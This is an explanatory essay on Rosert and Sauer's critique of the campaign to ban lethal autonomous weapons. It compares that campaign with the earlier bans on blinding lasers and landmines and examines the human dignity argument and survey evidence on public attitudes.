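# Why the campaign to ban killer robots stalled: Rosert and Sauer's comparison with earlier weapons bans

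## The campaign, the Geneva talks and the question Rosert and Sauer asked

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed, mostly at United Nations meetings in Geneva, whether international law should forbid or restrict such weapons. A coalition of non-governmental organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has pressed them for a ban. In May 2020, when the talks were in their seventh year and no treaty was close, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, political scientists at German universities, published *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a critique of the campaign's strategy. They asked how a legally binding rule on autonomous weapons could come about, and concluded that the campaign's approach probably would not work.

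### The weapons and the law

The definition depends on two functions, choosing the target and attacking it. A drone whose pilot watches a screen and fires the missile is not autonomous in this sense, no matter how much of the flying is done by software. Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that the term still had no generally agreed definition after several years of expert talks.

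The border is unclear in practice too. Some defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome, have long fired at incoming missiles and shells without anyone pressing a button. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, called these "automatic" rather than autonomous, because they repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits and aim at objects, not people. He admitted the line was artificial, since autonomy comes in degrees. At that time he thought only precursors and demonstrators of true autonomous weapons existed. Four years later, he and Rosert wrote in a footnote that a few weapons already in service did qualify, most notably the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it finds something to attack.

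Armed forces have solid reasons to want such weapons. The weapons need no radio link to an operator, which an enemy could jam, and they react without waiting for a human decision.

International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought and which weapons may be used. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and lawyers call a weapon indiscriminate if it cannot be used that way. The ban on anti-personnel landmines rests on this rule, because a buried mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The rule against unnecessary suffering, which is the basis for the ban on blinding laser weapons, protects combatants by forbidding weapons that injure them more cruelly than military purposes require.

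Both ideas appear in the full title of the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, in the phrases "excessively injurious" and "indiscriminate effects". The treaty, known as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework whose prohibitions and restrictions are set out in protocols. Each protocol covers a particular kind of weapon, and a state can join some and stay out of others. A ban on autonomous weapons inside the CCW would be a new protocol. The parties can adopt one, or set a mandate for talks about one, at their annual meetings or at the larger Review Conference, which they normally hold every five years.

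The CCW works by consensus, so it adopts a decision only if no party objects. A single country can therefore block an agreement that the majority wants, as Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out. Supporters of a ban need the assent of the states that are developing the weapons, and those states can often weaken a text just by signalling that they might object. Consensus does have one advantage for arms control, which Sauer mentioned in 2016, because the major military powers will have accepted any treaty that is adopted.

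### The talks up to May 2020

Representatives of seven organisations set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York in October 2012. It went public in London on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. Its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013), demanded a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using these weapons. It listed four main concerns: robots would lack the judgement to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military gain; it would be unclear who was responsible for an unlawful killing; states might rush into an arms race; and they might go to war more readily with fewer of their own soldiers at risk. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for her work against landmines, added a moral objection, saying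 that letting machines make life-and-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line".

Williams was one of several veterans of earlier campaigns. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch had worked on the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small bomblets) and blinding lasers. Thomas Nash had coordinated the coalition against cluster munitions. The campaign advertised this experience, which also helps to explain why it came to look so much like the earlier ones.

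The diplomats moved quickly at first. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that in 2013 the CCW parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, with a mandate "to discuss" questions about the technology. Three such meetings followed, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. Attendance rose from 87 states to 90 and then 94, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) called unusually high for an informal meeting.

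In December 2016 the Review Conference made the talks formal. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and asked it for a report. They did not ask it to negotiate. Two months earlier, Sauer had urged them to give the group a strong mandate to prepare new international law, preferably a ban. The campaign was still hopeful, and recalled in its comment on the decision, *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban*, that earlier expert groups had led to negotiations on new CCW protocols.

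The group had not begun negotiating a treaty by 2020. The parties repeatedly renewed its mandate, each time asking it to discuss the subject and report back. In November 2019 they could not agree to start work on a treaty. Instead, LeGrone reported in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW*, they endorsed a set of guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. For 2020 and 2021 they asked the experts to agree on advice about how to clarify and develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for such weapons. The campaign found this mandate convoluted and ambiguous, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the Geneva meetings. Article 36, a British member of the campaign, wrote in *Struggling for meaning at the CCW* that such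 a mandate left room for initiatives "pointing in radically different directions".

By then the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had grown to 160 organisations in 66 countries. Its *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) listed 30 governments in favour of a ban as of March 2020. China was on the list, but it supported only a ban on use, which would still let states develop and build the weapons. Most of the others were countries of the global South, and Austria was the only member of the European Union. Rosert and Sauer describe all 30 as parties to the CCW, but the United Nations' record of the 2016 conference lists Egypt as only a signatory and Ghana and Zimbabwe as non-parties, so probably slightly fewer than 30 had a say in Geneva. However, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 125 states, had called for a binding instrument in 2018, and many of its members were not among the 30.

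The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) listed eight states as firmly opposed to negotiating a treaty: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because the talks operated by consensus, any one of them could block a treaty.

### Two critics who wanted a treaty

Rosert was a junior professor of international relations at the University of Hamburg and the peace research institute there, and she studied how norms of warfare arise. Sauer was a senior researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. He also belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and other experts. The network co-founded the campaign, according to his author page at the International Review of the Red Cross. Their article appeared online in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy* on 30 May 2020 and in print in 2021.

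This criticism came from a sympathiser. In 2016 Sauer had called a ban the most prudent and desirable outcome. He had also given two warnings that anticipated the later article. He wrote that the CCW was known as a place "where good ideas go to die a slow death", and that the success against blinding lasers was of limited use as a precedent because autonomy matters far more to armed forces than those lasers ever did.

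In 2020, Rosert and Sauer argued that the campaign had modelled its strategy on earlier successful campaigns against inhumane weapons, although autonomous weapons differ from those weapons in ways that matter for the strategy. Like earlier campaigns, it argued that the weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, called for a ban, and seemed ready to move negotiations elsewhere if the Geneva talks failed. Rosert and Sauer recommended that the campaign instead argue from human dignity, demand a legal requirement of human control over weapons, and stay in the CCW but press it to decide by majority vote.

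Rosert and Sauer wrote while the campaign was under way and the expert group still had more than a year of work before the next Review Conference. Their article offers advice and a forecast, not an explanation of why a finished campaign failed. Its two comparison cases are blinding laser weapons and anti-personnel landmines. Cluster munitions, which a separate treaty banned in 2008, appear as occasional examples, without a case study.

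### How the framework works

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaigns using a framework drawn from research on how norms, or shared standards of behaviour, emerge. In outline, that research describes a sequence in which a committed group draws attention to a problem, describes it in a way that moves people, gathers allies, puts pressure on governments and finds a forum where governments can adopt a rule. The framework sorts these activities into strategies concerning the issue, the actors and the institution.

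**Issue-related strategy** is about the message. Its main tool is framing, which means describing an issue so that chosen features stand out. A good frame is simple, concrete and emotional. Opponents of incendiary weapons, for instance, made people think of burning Vietnamese children. Campaigners can strengthen a frame by "grafting", or attaching the new norm to one that people already accept. Opponents of cluster munitions did this when they described unexploded bomblets as effectively landmines, which were already stigmatized.

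**Actor-related strategy** is about people and organisations. A campaign first has to win over the gatekeepers, the few established organisations whose attention decides whether an issue advances. For humanitarian arms control these are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. International rule-making followed on small arms, which they took up, but not on depleted uranium, which they neglected. Rosert and Sauer say this is a correlation, and gatekeepers may also prefer causes that look winnable. The campaign then puts public pressure on governments, including by naming and shaming them, which works because they care about their reputation. It lobbies them with expert evidence and draft policies to change their beliefs. Finally, it builds coalitions in which organisations and friendly states pool what each can contribute. The campaign for the 2017 treaty prohibiting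 nuclear weapons did most of this at once. It brought the public back into the nuclear debate, revived the evidence on what the weapons do to people, and joined forces with academics, elder statesmen and states without nuclear arms.

**Institution-related strategy** concerns the forum for negotiations, which campaigners can choose, reform or leave for another. Autonomous weapons are an example of choosing a forum. The issue entered the United Nations through a report to the Human Rights Council in the summer of 2013, but the CCW became the main place for the talks. Reform means changing a forum's rules, as Rosert and Sauer wanted the CCW to do with consensus. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are examples of leaving, or venue shift. The CCW had failed to agree on either, so willing states negotiated outside it, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus proved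 impossible. One forum is better than another mostly because of its procedures, including who may attend and speak, how decisions are made and how much the public can see.

Everything on this list is something a campaign can do, or at least try to do. That suits an article meant to give advice, but it assumes that strategy has a large effect on the result. Someone who thinks the eight opponents were simply protecting a military advantage will doubt that better framing could have changed their position. Rosert and Sauer respond with research on earlier bans, which found that humanitarian campaigns can change what governments want and win agreements even against the interests of advanced military powers. The landmine treaty is the best evidence for this, but it was concluded without several of those powers, whose agreement is required in the CCW.

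### Why lasers and landmines

Rosert and Sauer give two reasons for their choice of cases. One is that diplomats and campaigners, in Geneva and elsewhere, were already regularly citing blinding lasers and landmines when they argued about whether autonomous weapons break humanitarian law.

The second reason has to do with method. Both cases ended in a ban, but the weapons and the negotiations had little in common. States banned blinding lasers inside the CCW, in a 1995 protocol, before armies had brought them into regular use. They banned anti-personnel landmines outside the CCW, in a 1997 treaty, after mines had maimed people for decades. Any features these two different efforts shared are good candidates for what made them succeed, and researchers can check whether the effort against autonomous weapons has them too. The differences between the cases, above all in the forum, show that states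 can reach a ban in more than one way.

Both earlier campaigns in the comparison succeeded, so it cannot show whether failed campaigns had the same features. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that it cannot rank the components by importance or identify a combination that is sufficient for success. They do say that it confirms the components are necessary, which is a strong claim to base on two successes and one undecided case. An unsuccessful campaign, such as the one on depleted uranium that they mention in passing, would have provided a harder test.

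## Two bans that succeeded: blinding lasers and landmines

The parties to the CCW considered both of Rosert and Sauer's precedents at their first Review Conference, in Vienna in the autumn of 1995. They met mainly because of a public outcry over landmines, but they deadlocked on mines and banned blinding lasers, which had attracted far less attention.

### Blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. A laser can also be a weapon itself. Its beam is silent, travels at the speed of light and needs no ammunition. It can disable a tank by destroying its optical sensors, and it can also destroy the crew's eyes. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) explains that visible and near-infrared light passes easily through the front of the eye, which focuses it on the retina. Binoculars make the injury worse because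 they collect more light.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Diplomats at the time classed lasers as "future weapons", which seemed less pressing than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland tried again at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, as Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, recalled in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). The conference only appealed to governments to respect humanitarian law when they developed new weapons.

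The Red Cross committee then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish the facts. The experts first considered whether anyone was likely to build these weapons in quantity. They then studied what lasers do to the eye, and compared blindness with other battle injuries because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, which dealt with the law, they disagreed about whether the rule against unnecessary suffering already made it illegal to blind soldiers with lasers, but the great majority wanted a specific treaty rule, preferably a new CCW protocol.

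It was hard to interest governments in a ban on blinding lasers, which were not indiscriminate and did not kill. Many officials accepted that the law should protect civilians but doubted that it should limit the harm soldiers do to each other in battle.

Rosert and Sauer identify three frames that supporters of a ban used to counter this indifference. All three shifted attention from an unfamiliar device to an injury that everyone understood. The first was the cruelty of the injury, which is permanent and can't be relieved by a prosthesis. The second was fear, since people can easily imagine going blind and dread it. The third was the cost to society of caring for blinded veterans who would struggle to find work.

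Rosert and Sauer say the Red Cross relied on expertise and did not mobilise the public or shame governments. That is broadly right, but Doswald-Beck describes more public work than they do. In September 1994 the Red Cross published a short brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It also briefed the press and recruited allies such as the World Blind Union and the Blinded Veterans Association, while national Red Cross societies lobbied politicians. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, called the use of such photographs a "particularly effective" public awareness campaign. The public effort was still small compared with the one against landmines.

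In 1993, France requested the Review Conference so that states could tighten the rules on mines. Sweden had to press persistently to keep room on the agenda for a new protocol on another weapon. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed it outright, arguing that it would hamper legitimate military uses of lasers. Decisions required consensus, so that objection alone could have blocked the protocol.

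That spring, a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser of its own. Doswald-Beck thought these seemingly discouraging developments helped the campaign, because governments could no longer treat the weapon as a distant possibility. They also supported the Red Cross's warning that blinding lasers would spread quickly, at about the price of an ordinary rifle. According to Human Rights Watch, this argument helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons.

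Pressure was also growing in Washington. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress urged the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States approved a contract for prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser on 31 August. The next day Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and supported negotiations for a ban. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser programme in October.

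Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. But Arkin also reported that by 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had all drawn up requirements for small laser systems, so campaigners probably changed how the Pentagon's leaders judged blinding lasers. The US concession was limited, though, because the United States kept its lasers for aiming and for attacking optical equipment.

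The negotiators in Vienna worded the ban on blinding lasers to protect other military uses of lasers, such as rangefinding. The Red Cross had proposed a general prohibition on blinding as a method of warfare, and most states would have accepted one limited to laser weapons. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. The German delegation replied that the victims mattered more than the potential defendants. A few states worked out a compromise in private and presented it to the others as the only one possible.

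The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), or Protocol IV, forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with corrective lenses. It applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Production remains legal. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them.

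The protocol also exempts blindness that is a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Critics saw a loophole, since a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact but blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argued that such blinding is deliberate, so the exemption cannot cover it. Within weeks of the conference, a US Army lawyer suggested that states had banned only the mass blinding of soldiers. Peters reported that Perry rejected this reading, but it showed that the wording was open to very different interpretations.

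### Landmines

Campaigners against landmines had a different problem, because the weapon was well known and few governments objected to it. Critics had called mines barbarous and cowardly when they first appeared in the nineteenth century, but armies came to accept them as a lawful and effective means of defence. The CCW's original protocol of 1980 put only weak limits on them.

Three organisations with experience in the field, Asia Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children, began the movement for a landmine ban with public appeals and reports. Data from field hospitals showed how many people mines were injuring and in how many places, and photographs showed some of the people who had lost limbs. Campaigners also documented the farmland that was unsafe to use, the cost of clearing it and the lifelong care that survivors needed.

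Campaigners also attacked the military case for landmines. They cited studies which found that mines had little offensive value and hardly affected the outcome of wars, and they compared mines to weapons of mass destruction, which also kill indiscriminately and can escape their users' control. Mines, once seen as protection for borders, came to be seen as a threat to the people living near them. This framing succeeded, although Rosert and Sauer note, drawing on earlier research, that some data contradicted the campaigners' portrayal of civilians as the most likely victims.

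Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and it grew to more than a thousand member organisations. Human Rights Watch brought money, professional campaigning and access to officials. The Red Cross joined a public advocacy campaign for the first time, while continuing its quiet diplomacy. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) recounted in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* that Diana, Princess of Wales, helped keep landmines in the news by visiting minefields in Angola and Bosnia. The campaign published lists of governments that supported or opposed a ban. Early steps by some states, such as Belgium's national ban, made it harder for others to justify refusing a ban.

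None of this was enough to secure a ban in the CCW. After the deadlock in Vienna, the parties resumed talks in 1996 and agreed on stricter rules. These still allowed anti-personnel mines and were more lenient on "smart" mines, built to disable themselves after a time, than on "dumb" ones. The result disappointed supporters of a ban so much that they decided to negotiate elsewhere.

Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, announced the new negotiations, known as the Ottawa process, in 1996. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights. Other states and the campaigners could attend as observers. The voting states could take decisions by a two-thirds majority, so a reluctant government could not block the text. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part, tried to weaken the treaty and never joined it. After 14 months, governments signed a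 ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines in December 1997.

The treaty no longer fits Rosert and Sauer's 2020 description, that it had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of these mines. Liang (2025) reports in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* that the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving in March 2025 because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026.

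Abramson (2026) wrote in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before, and that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to produce mines again. Ukraine had also declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. The United States, which is not a member, lifted its geographical limits on using mines in December 2025.

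ABC News (2026) reported in *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* that 162 countries were still bound by the landmine ban, although mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. According to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2026), 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The campaign's success in winning the treaty still stands, but the treaty looks weaker at restraining states that come to believe they need mines.

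Horowitz and Macdonald attribute the landmine campaign's success to its leadership, publicity and legal framing, but they also think it faced fairly weak opposition because major armies no longer considered mines necessary. By the 1990s, newer technologies could do most of what mines did. The five departing states, all on or near Russia's borders, have since reached a different judgement about whether they need mines for their own defence.

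### What the comparison can show

The two weapons had much in common as subjects for a campaign. People could recognise them, and each caused a characteristic injury, blindness from lasers and the loss of a limb from mines. Each also appeared to break a legal rule that states already accepted. Lasers appeared to violate the ban on causing unnecessary suffering, and mines the requirement to distinguish between civilians and combatants. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch took up both causes, and some governments took the lead, above all Sweden on lasers and Canada on mines.

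Supporters of the laser ban worked largely through experts and officials until all the parties to the CCW agreed, whereas the landmine campaign built a mass movement and won its treaty by going ahead without major opponents.

Rosert and Sauer's own account of the laser ban is evidence against their claim that the components they studied are necessary for a campaign to succeed. By their description, the Red Cross did not mobilise the public or shame governments, and the forum was not particularly favourable, yet the ban passed. One could answer that the brochure and the Human Rights Watch report count as public pressure, but by that standard almost any campaign would include public pressure.

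The two histories also contain failures, although Rosert and Sauer do not compare them with the successes. The most useful is the landmine campaign's failure to win a ban at the CCW Review Conference, despite having hospital data, photographs, a legal argument, a large coalition and sympathetic governments. The same conference, under the same consensus rule, approved a ban on blinding lasers, which had a weaker campaign behind it.

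The strength of the campaigns cannot explain that result. A more likely explanation is that armies had relied on mines for decades, whereas no country was thought to have fielded blinding lasers in significant numbers. States therefore gave up little by banning the lasers, and even less because the ban was narrowly worded.

Strategy still mattered in both cases. Governments ignored the proposal on lasers in 1986 but accepted a version of it nine years later, after the Red Cross had gathered its evidence and campaigners had put pressure on Washington. The landmine campaign lost in the CCW, but enough governments supported it to write a treaty without the others. However, Rosert and Sauer's framework doesn't count how much armed forces want a weapon as a separate factor. They treat military value mainly as a belief that campaigners can try to change, and that belief was easier to change for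 landmines once armies had other ways to do the same job.

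## Autonomous weapons: why the earlier message fitted badly

Rosert and Sauer found little to criticise in how the campaign against autonomous weapons dealt with people and organisations. The effort began among academics. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, formed in 2009, spent several years warning other experts, but the issue made little political progress until Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012 and 2013. By May 2020 the campaign's members were briefing diplomats at side events in Geneva and New York and lobbying governments at home. Governments almost unanimously credited civil society with putting the issue on the United Nations' arms control agenda.

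The campaign reached the wider public mostly online, with help from allies who were not members. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter against the weapons. According to Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with more than 22,000 other people. The institute was also behind "Slaughterbots", a widely watched short film about tiny drones that hunt down individuals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell advised on the film.

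Rosert and Sauer thought this work was as helpful to a ban as similar work against lasers and mines had been. They thought the campaign's weaknesses were its message and its choice of forum.

### Four faults in the message

The earlier campaigners had simple messages, such as that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians. "Killer robots" is also a simple phrase, and journalists like it and usually illustrate it with a picture of the Terminator. Rosert and Sauer feared that the name made the weapons sound like science fiction. Opponents of a ban could then dismiss the Geneva talks as premature speculation, much as diplomats had once put off dealing with lasers by calling them "future weapons".

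Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, had tested the wording in 2013. She asked 1,000 Americans about handing targeting decisions to machines, using dry military terms for half of them and "lethal robots" or "killer robots" for the other half. She reported on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference, and that any difference was within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the label was not scaring people into opposing the weapons. It is less relevant to Rosert and Sauer's worry, because Carpenter measured whether people opposed the weapons, not whether they thought the matter urgent. She also said that campaigners had chosen the label mainly to interest the media, which seemed to have worked.

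A diplomat would now struggle to call the whole subject of autonomous weapons speculative. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as an important feature of the war in Ukraine. People often use "autonomous" loosely, though, including for drones whose targets a person still picks.

A deeper difficulty is that autonomy is a function that a weapon may perform only some of the time. An air force might fly a drone by remote control in the morning, with a pilot choosing every target, then switch on software in the afternoon that lets the drone choose for itself. The airframe, sensors and missiles are the same, and someone watching from the ground would notice no change, yet only the afternoon flight involves an autonomous weapon. A landmine, by contrast, is the same kind of weapon at all times, so an inspector can recognise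 it, count it and watch someone destroy it.

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, explained why this doesn't fit the usual approach to arms control, in which states define a type of weapon and then limit or ban it. Almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions, and its parts may be spread across a network, which makes it hard to say where the weapon begins and ends. He concluded that the long effort in Geneva to define "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had been misconceived from the start, and that some states had used the lack of a definition as an excuse for delay. The difficulty of defining these weapons also makes them harder to stigmatise, because campaigners need a clear line between what is acceptable and what is not. Rosert and Sauer admitted in a footnote that, by their own argument, they should have stopped using the term, and said they kept it for the reader's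 convenience.

Autonomous weapons do not cause a distinctive injury. A missile wounds people in the same way whether a pilot or a program picked the target. Opponents of mines could show lost limbs, and opponents of lasers could at least show soldiers blinded by gas, but in 2020 the campaign against autonomous weapons had no comparable injury to show.

The last fault concerned the campaign's most prominent charge, that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Mines will never be able to do this, but Rosert and Sauer thought it possible, though unlikely, that weapons guided by software would. Opponents of a ban were already raising the possibility, which drew campaigners into hypothetical arguments about future technology. Even if the charge stayed true, it might justify only restrictions, such as confining the weapons to the high seas, where there are few civilians. Autonomous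 weapons do violate the principle that people should keep meaningful control over the use of force, but that principle was not yet binding law.

Sharkey, a computer scientist who also wants a ban, considers the charge the most convincing argument for one. Sensors can detect people, she writes, but a machine lacks the understanding to recognise that insurgents are burying their dead, or that someone has forced a child to carry a rifle. She saw no good reason to expect machines to acquire that understanding. Her examples describe a real difficulty, but her forecast rests on the machines of the 2010s, and AI has advanced a great deal since. A treaty meant to last for decades is safer with a justification that does not depend on such forecasts.

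Generalizing from these mismatches, Rosert and Sauer observed that scholars of norms had studied whether a frame suits its audience and that audience's existing values, but had almost entirely overlooked whether it suits the issue. The charge of indiscriminateness suits its audience well because nearly everyone agrees that civilians deserve protection, but it suits the issue badly because it picks out a defect that autonomous weapons may have today and lose later. The comparison of cluster munitions with landmines suited both its audience and the issue, since unexploded bomblets lie in the ground and kill people years afterwards.

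The idea is useful, but we cannot tell from a single undecided case how much a badly fitting frame harms a campaign. In 2021 Sauer gave equal weight to another obstacle, the exceptional military value that states see in autonomy. He wrote that autonomy speeds up reactions and lets one person direct dozens or hundreds of machines, and that armies have no substitute for it, although they had substitutes for mines. A better message would have met the same resistance.

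### The argument from human dignity

Rosert and Sauer's first remedy was to base the case on human dignity, an argument they had set out a year earlier in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019). When an autonomous weapon kills, they argued, the victim becomes a data point in a process that cannot understand what taking a life means. This treats a person as an object, which is wrong however accurately the machine selects its targets. At the very least, a human should make the decision to kill.

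They claimed two advantages for this argument. The first is moral, because objecting only to the danger for civilians implies that using these weapons against soldiers is acceptable, although soldiers have dignity too. The second is strategic, because better sensors or software cannot refute the objection. They did not claim to have discovered the argument, which Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, had raised in 2013 and Human Rights Watch had used in reports. But Rosert and Sauer complained that it usually came second to the legal case. For instance, the ten possible guiding principles that the Geneva experts drew up in 2018 did not mention dignity.

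Rosert and Sauer argued that a death without a human decision behind it is arbitrary and denies the victim recognition as a human being. This was their reply to the obvious objection that the victim is dead whoever or whatever did the killing. They thought the lack of a human decision mattered even more for the society that does the killing. Democracies already fight wars with little political or financial effect on most citizens, and if no soldier has to live with having killed, they may lose touch with humanitarian values completely.

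Sharkey reviews several harder objections from philosophers. Dieter Birnbacher argues that dignity belongs to individuals and stands for a small set of basic rights, such as freedom from severe humiliation. He accepts that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by causing them extreme dread, but argues that missiles and drones under remote control could do the same. Adam Saxton points out that war generally sacrifices people to military objectives, so autonomy alone cannot be what makes a weapon undignified. Ariadna Pop finds that campaigners rarely explain what they mean by dignity. If it means a person's capacity to make free choices, any force that harms people violates it. She would leave the concept out of the debate until there is some agreement on its meaning.

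Rosert and Sauer answered the complaint about vagueness by pointing out that the law of war already depends on terms that are hard to define, such as "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". This is a fair reply, although long legal use has settled at least some of the meaning of those terms. Sharkey gives an example of the trouble vagueness can cause. When scientists threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over its weapons research, its president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", but nobody could tell which projects that excluded.

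The reply also leaves open what is special about being killed by a machine. Sauer later cited a 2006 German Constitutional Court ruling that struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The judges held that the state may not use the passengers as mere instruments for saving others. The ruling shows that dignity can outweigh the number of lives saved, but not that a machine's decision adds a further wrong, because a human pilot would have fired at the airliner. That further claim depends on the intuition that a killer should be able to understand what killing is. Sauer himself allowed an exception for a warship fighting for its survival, whose automatic defences might endanger the crews of attacking aircraft.

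Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity, but that other weapons do too. She advises campaigners to combine dignity with arguments about law, technology and global security. She accepts Rosert and Sauer's point that an appeal to dignity produces a strong gut reaction, which could help a campaign.

Rosert and Sauer's 2019 and 2020 articles are also in tension. In 2019 they conceded that dignity was not a crucial point of reference in the CCW, which deals with humanitarian law, but argued that the debate did not have to stay there and that dignity would carry weight in places such as the General Assembly. In 2020 they recommended both using the dignity argument and staying in the CCW, without explaining how the argument would win over delegations there. They seem to have hoped that public pressure would persuade them.

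### What moves the public

That hope depends on whether appeals to dignity move people. Rosert and Sauer predicted that they would make the public reject the weapons more strongly. Early polls were encouraging. Amnesty International (2019) reported that 66% of opponents in an international survey were concerned that the weapons would "cross a moral line", while 54% worried that they would be unaccountable. In a survey the campaign commissioned in December 2020, 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed the weapons and 21% supported them (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong*, 2021).

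In polls like these, people judge the weapons in the abstract and give up nothing by objecting. They may answer differently when the alternative is worse. In an earlier American experiment, for instance, support rose when respondents read that the weapons were more effective than others or would protect US troops, according to Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

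Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, compared the competing objections directly. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a United Nations operation against the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone with a remote pilot or one that chooses its own target. The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups, which received different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents:

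| Information given | Effect on preference for the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% preferred it |
| Equal risk for both drones | Odds about twice as high as with no information |
| Equal risk, and officers would be held accountable | No significant change from equal risk alone |
| Somewhat higher risk for the piloted drone | Odds about ten times as high as with equal risk |
| Much higher risk for the piloted drone | No significant further change |

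People evidently assumed that the machine would make more mistakes. When the researchers asked a separate sample of 300 Americans to estimate the risk, the answers averaged about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Even people who thought the risks were roughly equal tended to prefer the piloted drone.

To study concerns about dignity, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 836 of the original participants again a month later. They asked whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People who scored high on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But many were willing to set the concern aside when the piloted drone was even modestly more likely to hit civilians. In a separate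 survey of 1,037 Americans, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to do so, but 71% saw no difference in dignity.

These results support half of Rosert and Sauer's case. As they had warned, opposition based on the machines' errors could collapse if the machines became more accurate than people. But concern for dignity did not hold firm either, and most respondents did not connect their moral unease with that word. Several essentially made the dignity argument without using the term, writing that a human should make the decision.

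However, the study did not test the prediction itself. Participants did not read an appeal to dignity before choosing a drone, so the results show how people's existing concerns relate to their choices, but not whether a campaign could strengthen those concerns. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recommended combining moral arguments with arguments about accidents, which is close to Sharkey's advice.

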